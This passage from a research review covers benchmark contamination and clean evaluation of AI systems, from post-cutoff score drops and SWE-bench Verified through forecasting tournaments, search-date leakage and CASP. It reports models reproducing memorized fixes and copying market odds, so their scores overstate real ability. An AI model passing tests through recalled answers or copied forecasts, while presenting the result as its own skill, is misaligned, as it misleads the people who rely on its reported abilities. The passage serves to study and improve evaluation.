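Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, compared GPT-4's results on problems from before and after its September 2021 cutoff. They used 6,693 earlier and 1,378 later problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 765 earlier and 72 later ones from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program.

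Roberts and colleagues also looked for a sign of memorization that is harder to confuse with difficulty than the drop in scores. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, where programmers publish code. If GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should do better on problems that appeared there more often, but only on those from before the cutoff. The results fitted this pattern for both Project Euler and Codeforces, and the researchers concluded that contamination was likely. Project Euler is the more convincing case. GPT-4 had to state the final number without running any code, so it is suspicious that it solved any of the earlier puzzles, and it solved none of the later ones. The researchers acknowledge that Codeforces problems changed in many ways over the years.

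One recommendation is to release benchmarks gradually. LiveCodeBench does this, and its makers keep adding new problems from programming sites such as LeetCode. The first release had 400 problems published between May 2023 and March 2024, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on the problems published after their training cutoffs.

Wu and colleagues point out that a newly published problem may still repeat an old one, so they build AntiLeakBench from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. Their software finds these changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates. For example, Lionel Messi's club was Paris Saint-Germain until June 2023 and Inter Miami from July. The software then writes a question about the new fact and supplies a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. It leaves out facts that reverted to an earlier value, such as when a player returned to his old club.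 In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options include the outdated answer.

Most of the models did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5% over the test period, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores.

That is probably true, but interference from outdated knowledge may also cause part of the drop. The passage contains the answer in both periods, so a model that relied only on the passage and read it carefully would score the same throughout. Memory agrees with the passage on older facts, but on newer ones it may supply a wrong answer that competes with the passage. If so, the later scores understate how well the model reads. Lai and Huang's results show how strong this competition can be. When they gave GPT-5.1 a passage with a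 false answer, it adopted that answer for 43% of events from before the cutoff and 92% of those from after it.

### How the wording of a question can remove the drop

Scores on RealMath, a set of questions that a language model wrote from theorems in recent mathematics papers, did not drop after the cutoff. This was odd, because such papers are common in training data. Zhang and colleagues set out to explain it in *Test of Time*, and first repeated the result on a larger scale. They gathered 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of them into questions that each had a single answer and took at least five steps of reasoning. After checks by hand, 1,643 questions remained.

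The team tested eight models without web search, two each from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. In physics, all eight did better on questions from after their cutoffs, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six did better, while Llama-3.3-70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. Across the 16 combinations of model and subject, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

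That interval is probably too narrow. It treats the 16 results as independent, but the models answered the same questions, so easy papers in 2025 would have raised all their scores. The rise was also uneven, averaging 3.6 points in physics and only 0.8 in mathematics. These results don't establish that models get better after their cutoffs, but they do rule out a large average drop on questions of this kind.

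The researchers then made a second kind of question from the same source by removing five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asking the model to fill them in. On 400 of the papers, with another copy of o4-mini grading the answers, three models scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On the papers behind RealMath, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower. Two measures of word overlap mostly agreed, although one showed a slight rise for Llama-4-Scout.

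The smaller drops are weak evidence by themselves. With 2,000 blanks split evenly around a cutoff, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points if the blanks were independent, and it is larger because blanks in the same abstract are related. The drops on the RealMath papers are stronger evidence, as is the fact that nearly all the changes are in the same direction.

Rewriting had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench. The team had o4-mini reword the 400 problems from the first release, changing the names, the setting and the test values while keeping the method of solution. A problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. On multiple-choice questions about events in the news, rewording the question while keeping the answer options shrank the drop for two of three models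 and reversed it for the third:

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

To look for a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues turned to OLMo2-7B, whose training data are public. They picked 40 papers known to be in those data and made one question of each kind from every paper. They then used influence functions, as Ruis and colleagues had, to estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. The estimated influence of a document z is approximately

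−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the training loss on the document. The two gradients, marked ∇, give the directions in which changing the parameters would raise f and L fastest. G describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters, and λ keeps the calculation stable.

The team ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper came first in 77.5% of cases and was always in the top three. For the questions written by o4-mini, it came first in 17.5% of cases and was in the top three in 25%.

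This fits the idea that a rewritten question is less likely to trigger recall of its source. However, a fill-in-the-blank question is mostly a copy of the abstract, so the shared wording may explain much of the influence. A high ranking also doesn't prove that the model relied on the paper to answer correctly, and the sample included only one model and 40 papers.

### Why a drop, or its absence, does not settle the matter

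A simplified equation shows the difficulty. Let r be the number of points that recall adds to the score before the cutoff, and d the number of points by which later questions are easier, with a negative d if they are harder. Then

change in score after the cutoff = d − r

A change in score after the cutoff cannot by itself separate the effect of recall from a change in question difficulty. A rise of 2 points could mean that recall added nothing and the later questions were 2 points easier, or that recall added 5 points and the later questions were 7 points easier. A drop of 5 points could come entirely from harder questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rapid growth in the number of papers may have brought in more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. They explicitly decline to treat the lack of a drop as evidence that a benchmark is clean.

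The equation also leaves out other causes of a drop. A model that refuses to discuss recent events will show one whatever its training data contained, and so may a model whose outdated knowledge gets in the way. And r can be small even when the source of a question was in the training data, as it seems to be for questions written from theorems. Those questions are contaminated under the definition used here if the paper states the answer, but the model gains little from having seen it. Rewording a question doesn't guarantee that the gain will be small, however, since Spiesberger and colleagues raised scores by training models on reworded copies of test questions.

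Training on text that resembles a test can raise a model's score about as much as training on the test itself. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) further pretrained an older model, GPT-2 Large, on either a test set or different examples of the same task. For summarization, both usually helped about equally. A model may therefore do better on older questions because it has read more material like them, even if it never saw those questions.

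A before-and-after comparison is most informative when it includes a control and tests for a pattern that difficulty alone would not explain, such as the link Roberts and colleagues found between models' scores on problems and copies of those problems on GitHub. Researchers can also look for direct signs of recall in the model's output.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found such signs in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used programming tests, which it released in August 2024. The test has 500 tasks based on problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check the result. The original fixes and later versions of the code that included them were already public.

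OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) describes two problems with the benchmark, one of which is that many of its tests are unfair. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

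The other problem is recall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the task didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the remark that this parameter might have been "added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce it, so the model was using what it had learned in training about a later release to repair an earlier one.

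OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the correct fix, so a second model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment in the code that another fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier.

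The two problems make each other worse. A good programmer who has never seen the original fix will fail a test that requires an unstated name, while a model that has memorized the fix can pass. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If none of them can be solved fairly, a model that hasn't memorized the fixes could score at most about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would then reflect programming ability less and less. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*, though it has run models on 484 of the tasks.

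OpenAI's evidence shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. The company doesn't report how many tasks the models recalled or how they scored without those tasks, so we can't tell how many points they gained. It recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which also uses public code. Similar questioning revealed some contamination there too, but it was much rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

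## Forecasting questions

The surest way to keep an answer out of a model's training data is to ask the question before the answer exists. In live forecasting, researchers record a model's prediction before the event happens, so the test doesn't depend on the developer's stated training cutoff. The model can also search the web, because no page reports the result yet.

A live test has four steps:

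1. An organiser writes a question with a deadline and exact rules for deciding the answer. In early 2026, for instance, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock-market listing before March 15.
2. Each forecaster submits a probability. The organiser locks it at a set time, and later news cannot change it.
3. After the deadline, the organiser applies the rules and resolves the question, which means declaring the official outcome. Questions with ambiguous rules may have to go.
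4. The organiser scores every forecast against the outcome.

Mistakes can enter at the third step. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or in disputed ways. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers had an AI search tool resolve questions, and it got 1–5% of them wrong.

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

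(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a strike will end by June, and it does. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The model then gives 30% to a minister's resignation, and she stays, for a score of 0.09. Finally it gives 90% to the passage of a bill that fails, for a score of 0.81. The average is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Two decent forecasts did not make up for one confident mistake.

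The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term vanishes when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 5% chance, so a test full of unlikely events gives everybody low scores.

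Paleka and colleagues show how this can distort a ranking. In their example, half of 100 questions are coin tosses and the other half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but has no insight into the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but averages 0.15 on the coin tosses scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions for comparison.

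### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus provides such a comparison in a tournament series called FutureEval. Each entrant is a bot that consists of one or more language models in a harness, software that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and checks its work. The bot that won in spring 2026 gathered news through several search services before forecasting, and it combined the results of several runs.

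In that spring tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Metaculus Pro forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It chose a team of ten bots by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

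The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. If the bots gave 50% to the true outcome and the professionals gave 60%, the bots would score about −18. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

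| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026 (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time, but this doesn't prove that they are. The 95% interval for the spring season ran from −4.87 to 2.37. At the lower end, the bots would typically have given a probability of about 57% to an outcome that the professionals put at 60%. But the change since mid-2025 is far too large to be noise.

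The result applies to the best bots combined into a team. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so averaging the forecasts of many mediocre bots did not produce good forecasts.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. Bots that Metaculus itself entered came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Specialised bots did much better. On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.) AI systems finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026), and no AI had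 won the Cup before.

First place in a large contest is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams. Many questions in one season can depend on the same event, such as an election, and a contestant who bets on one outcome will look skilled on all of them if that outcome occurs. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately tried to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. If enough bots enter, one of them will probably make the right bets by luck.

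### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Software generates half of its questions, called dataset questions, from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms where people bet or vote on one-off events.

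In October 2025, the superforecasters still led GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

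The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the two never competed on the same events. The institute adjusts statistically for difficulty, but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects to the kind of question used. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and Good Judgment thinks sports records provide most of the answer. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about the questions is easy to check and seems fair.

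The results suggest that the best AI systems do about as well as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. The systems could not have recalled the answers, but they may have relied on expertise learned from human writing.

### What a forecast can inherit

A forecaster can borrow someone else's estimate without knowing the answer. The simplest thing to borrow is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened before. If governments of a certain type have lost eight of their last ten elections, 80% is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next one will lose. The election results are public records, not expert opinion, but good human forecasters use and write about the method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it.

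Metaculus also gives its own bots some of this method. In its standard prompt, it asks the model to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about, and adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A bot that follows this advice is using expert technique whether or not it learned any in pretraining. For dataset questions, running a simple program that extrapolates each series from its past values would show how much of the bot's score this technique accounts for.

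Published forecasts are easier to copy than methods. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question on the prediction site Manifold, which asked whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023. A model that was trained on those pages, or could look them up, could match the human crowd by repeating its odds, which would make a comparison between the two circular.

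ForecastBench makes it possible to measure the effect because its organisers ran their baseline models twice on the same market questions, once with the market's price in the prompt and once without. On these platforms the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability, so a price of 36 cents means 36%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compares the two runs using ForecastBench's own index, on which higher scores are better and a constant forecast of 50% scores about 50.

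| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they were not shown the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores by a median of nearly 16 points per run, but they still did worse than if they had copied it. Most of their apparent skill therefore came from the crowd that set the price.

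Some of the 16 points may reflect news rather than expertise. The baseline models lacked the search tools that tournament entrants can use, so the price was also their only source of recent information. A model with access to news might lose much less without the price. To separate the two, researchers would have to run a system with full access to news but not to odds or published predictions. This is hard to arrange on the open web because journalists quote the odds.

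Using the price as the baseline asks a harder question, which is whether a forecaster adds anything to what the crowd already knows. ForecastBench's market scores come close to answering it. For each question, the organisers subtract the price's Brier score from the forecaster's:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

where m is the market price on the day the forecast was due. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the price. Dominus tested 527 entrants this way. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. That is slightly harsh, because the price in the prompt was ten days older than the price used for scoring. On a more lenient comparison, with the price that entrants had seen, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard still did no better than a copy.

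The two entrants that came closest to beating the market were Cassi AI's system, at −0.022, and the superforecasters, at −0.017. Each result would be significant if it were the only test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues for treating each as the only test because other people had singled out these two entrants beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but Cassi AI's system attracted attention because it had already done well on the same leaderboard, so luck probably contributed to its result.

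The human forecasters also saw the price, and one superforecaster described a price of 36% as "about right" in their notes. Matching the price therefore does not indicate a defect specific to machines. Good Judgment points to a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen, which is hard to explain without copying. But matching the price does not by itself prove copying, because a good independent forecaster would also agree with a good market most of the time.

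Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the crowd's forecast, rather than trying to hide it, and scoring only the model's improvement on that forecast. This would show whether the model knows something the crowd does not, but not whether that knowledge came from another expert whom the crowd had ignored.

The Metaculus comparison offers some evidence against simple copying. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, and in spring 2026 the two teams did well on different questions. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. If both teams had repeated one consensus, their results would not have differed so much. The bots could still have read the odds on a betting site or an analyst's forecast in the news.

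AI forecasters may also share the blind spots of human ones. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. The models may have inherited the human experts' assumptions, or the evidence available to both groups may have misled them.

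Alexander writes that AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Prediction markets seldom offer conditional questions, so models have fewer human forecasts to copy. The result is consistent with the idea that copying helps models on ordinary questions, but the models also seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones.

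### Backtests and the questions that give themselves away

Live tests are slow. A backtest avoids the wait by asking a model to predict past events as if they had not happened yet. For example, researchers might take a model whose training data ended in June, give it only news from before September, and ask about an election in November. They already know who won, so they can score the forecast immediately. But a backtest can go wrong in several ways that a live test cannot.

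One problem with backtests is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher includes the question in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed by then. Similarly, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear in a 2024 backtest only if the war has already started, so a model that knows the date of the test can answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan.

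Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved. Test designers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

A related problem affects questions that researchers write from news reports after the events. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the answers lean towards yes. The questions can also be strangely specific. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. In the dataset that included this question, even weak classifiers could use such patterns to answer more than 80%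 of yes-or-no questions correctly. Other reasonable questions are never written. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, so the dataset will have no question about its revenue later that year, although a forecaster in 2024 might well have faced one.

Answers can also leak if a model's stated training cutoff is earlier than its real one. A gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question reduces this risk, but it doesn't prevent leaks from web pages that the model retrieves during the test.

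### Search engines that return the future

Most forecasting systems need to look things up. In a backtest, researchers usually let them use an ordinary search engine with a date filter meant to return only pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google and, for 389 of the questions, from DuckDuckGo. They set the filter to exclude everything after the day the question opened.

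Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (states the answer). Two people also graded 134 of the pages. The model agreed with them 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by one grade.

| Worst leak among the pages for a question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major leak or worse (grade 3 or 4) | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
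| The answer itself (grade 4) | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |

About a third of all the pages contained information from after the cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways it got there:

- Someone had updated the page. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023.
- The article was old but its surroundings were new. Beside a 2016 article about North Korea, a list of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
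- The page gave a false date. One claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that there had not been one by 2024.

The false dates matter because some researchers check the date on each page as a second safeguard, and the page about NATO would have passed this check. Leaks were more common for older questions, whose pages had more time to change. For questions from 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of pages contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025.

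To see how much the leaks helped, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff, using different groups of the pages from Google.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
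| Pages with a major leak or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Pages with the answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Fewer than five leaky pages per question cut the mean score, where lower is better, from 0.24 to 0.108 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). More than 70 clean pages per question made no difference. With clean pages, the model gave the correct outcome a probability of about 70% or more on half the questions, but its confident mistakes raised the mean score to roughly what a constant 50% forecast would get.

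This effect is an upper estimate for a typical backtest. El Lahib and colleagues picked the 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer away, whereas Google searches for most questions returned no such page. A real system would also see leaky and clean pages together, which the experiment did not test. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. Still, a much smaller improvement would be enough to make a mediocre forecaster look excellent.

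Filtering out pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues note that an article that now reports the outcome may originally have predicted the opposite. Removing it spares the model a misleading source that a forecaster at the time would have read. Search rankings can also leak information, even when every page is old, because they can reflect what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, prominent results concerned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

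### Lookahead bias and instructions to forget

In a backtest, a model can also use information from its training data that dates from after the supposed prediction, a problem economists call lookahead bias. The risk is particularly high when researchers apply a recent model to old documents, for example to measure how well the text of a company's report predicted its later share price.

Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa proposed a direct test in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). If a model predicts events that nobody could have predicted from the document it was given, the knowledge must have come from somewhere else. In one application, they gave a model transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors, and asked what risks lay ahead. A model that warns of a pandemic after reading a 2019 call is using information about 2020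 from its training data. In the second application, they asked for election winners based on the candidates' biographies. They found lookahead bias in both.

The bias may not affect every task. In Li and colleagues' earnings experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol could recall past results on request, but memory gave it no clear advantage when it made forecasts from documents. A model may not use an answer it has memorized when the prompt provides other material to work from.

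Telling a model to ignore anything it knows from after a certain date cannot remove what it learned in training, and researchers have no independent way to check that it has followed the instruction. A model that avoids naming the winner of an election may still give that candidate a higher probability because it has seen the result. Sarkar and Vafa warn against relying on such prompts. In an experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, a similar instruction barely reduced GPT-4o's word-for-word recall of bills, though the effect on forecasts might be different.

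The company FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* compares backtesting a language model to backtesting a human trader. No one can sincerely say what they would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote, because they cannot forget how it went. A simple statistical model doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the numbers the researcher supplies, but a language model does. Researchers can therefore backtest a language model only on events after its training data ended, unless they train one on text from before a chosen date.

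### The case for backtesting

Backtests remain useful despite these faults because live results are slow to arrive. A new system must wait 50 days to enter ForecastBench's main ranking, and questions about the following year take a year to resolve. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Someone testing which of ten small changes improved a forecasting system cannot run a four-month tournament for each.

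Sample size is a bigger problem than speed. Metaculus's spring tournament had 99 shared questions, which gave a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1 point would take around 1,300 questions, or more than four years of tournaments at three a year. A backtest can include that many at once, but the margin shrinks less if the questions all come from the same few months, because a single event may decide many of them.

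Some leaks also matter less when researchers only want to compare systems, because all the scores may rise together if every system gets the same questions that reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have proved that any published result was too high. They add that systems may differ in how well they exploit a leak, which would make the ranking wrong too.

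The best available remedy for leaks from the web is an archive frozen at the question date. When a question opens, FutureSearch's software agents collect and store the text of everything they can find about it, usually 10,000 to 20,000 pages. Months later, a new forecasting system can search that archive without access to the live web. Edits made to an article after the question opens do not change the archived copy. The company's first set covered about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and its second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. FutureSearch sells forecasts and uses these archives to develop its product, but El Lahib and colleagues, who have no such stake, also recommend frozen archives.

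They have not tested whether the archives work, however, and they identify one remaining weakness. The system in FutureSearch's published study ranked the stored pages with a live Google search, so present-day ideas about relevance could still affect what the model read first. An archive can also lack a page that a forecaster would have wanted, because the agents had to guess in advance what would be useful. An archive is a clean test only until developers train new models on text from after the questions resolved. Those models may know the answers, so the organisers then need new questions.

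A frozen archive also preserves the predictions experts and betting markets had made by the day it was frozen, so a model can copy them as easily as it could have at the time. But because researchers control the archive, they can run the same model on the same questions twice, once with the published predictions and once after removing every page that contains one. They can then measure how far the score falls, which they can't do in a live test.

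## New protein structures and unpublished experimental results

A laboratory often knows a result for months before publishing it. During that time, the result can serve as an unpublished answer that can't be found with a search engine or inferred from betting odds. Biologists have used results this way since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years.

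### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, is fairly easy, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP asks teams to predict the shape from the sequence. CASP (2026) describes the latest round, CASP17, which had three steps:

1. Laboratories told the organisers about structures that they had solved or were about to solve, and that they expected to make public before September 2026.
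2. Between late April and the end of July, the organisers released the sequences. Teams had until the end of August to submit predicted structures.
3. As the measured structures became available, independent assessors compared the predictions with them. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.

The test works only if laboratories keep their results private for a few months. For RNA and DNA targets, the organisers planned a shorter prediction period because laboratories can obtain some of these structures quickly. Many proteins work in groups, and the organisers at first asked teams to predict a group's shape without telling them how many copies of each chain it contained. They then released the same target again with those numbers. According to CASP's published count, 269 teams registered, and the organisers released 31 protein targets without the copy numbers and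 19 with them.

The main accuracy score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid is from its true position, using one carbon atom to represent each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the largest percentage of amino acids that the program can bring within 1 ångström of their true positions, and the other terms are the equivalent percentages for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.) If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 92, the score is their average, 68. A perfect prediction scores 100. The wide thresholds give partial credit for a roughly correct shape. But the score leaves out most of the atoms, including many that affect whether a drug will bind.

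The contest's most famous result came in 2020, at CASP14, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. The organisers had informally considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. For the hardest group of targets, which had no usable relative among known structures, the median was 87.0. Predictions of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together, improved greatly in 2022.

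By CASP16, in 2024, predicting the structures of single proteins was a nearly solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants missed no target's overall fold. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room to improve predictions of the backbone's path, although local details can still be wrong. Complexes were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, were highly challenging, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right. CASP's organisers describe the 2024 results as a possible plateau and chose the 2026 categories to focus on the failures.

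The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on November 30, 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for China's Xinhua news agency, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidate structures. A ranking only compares entrants with one another, so first place for immune complexes doesn't show how accurate the team's predictions were.

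### Learning from measurements instead of opinions

Most CASP entrants are not language models. In 2024, most groups that predicted complexes built on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, neural networks made for that task. Their main training targets are laboratory-measured atomic coordinates from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, not annotators' opinions about a protein's shape.

AlphaFold has no human labellers to outperform, because its targets are measurements, and a prediction that disagrees with a good measurement is usually wrong. The more important test compares it with older measurements, to see whether it can predict a shape that a biologist could not get by copying the nearest structure in the archive.

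Measurement and opinion are not perfectly separate here. Crystallographers use judgement when they fit atoms to blurred data, and the archive preserves those judgements. The designers of AlphaFold 2 also built biological knowledge into the network, such as the fact that related proteins in different species contain clues to shape, because when two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. Some of the training targets were also labelled by an earlier model rather than measured. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained an early version of the network on measured structures, used it to predict about 350,000 more, and then trained the final network on a mixture of the two. Still, all of this is far from repeating an expert's published answer. In structure prediction, the main alternative to real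 generalization as an explanation for accurate results is that the training data contained near-duplicates of the test proteins.

### How a new structure can have an old answer

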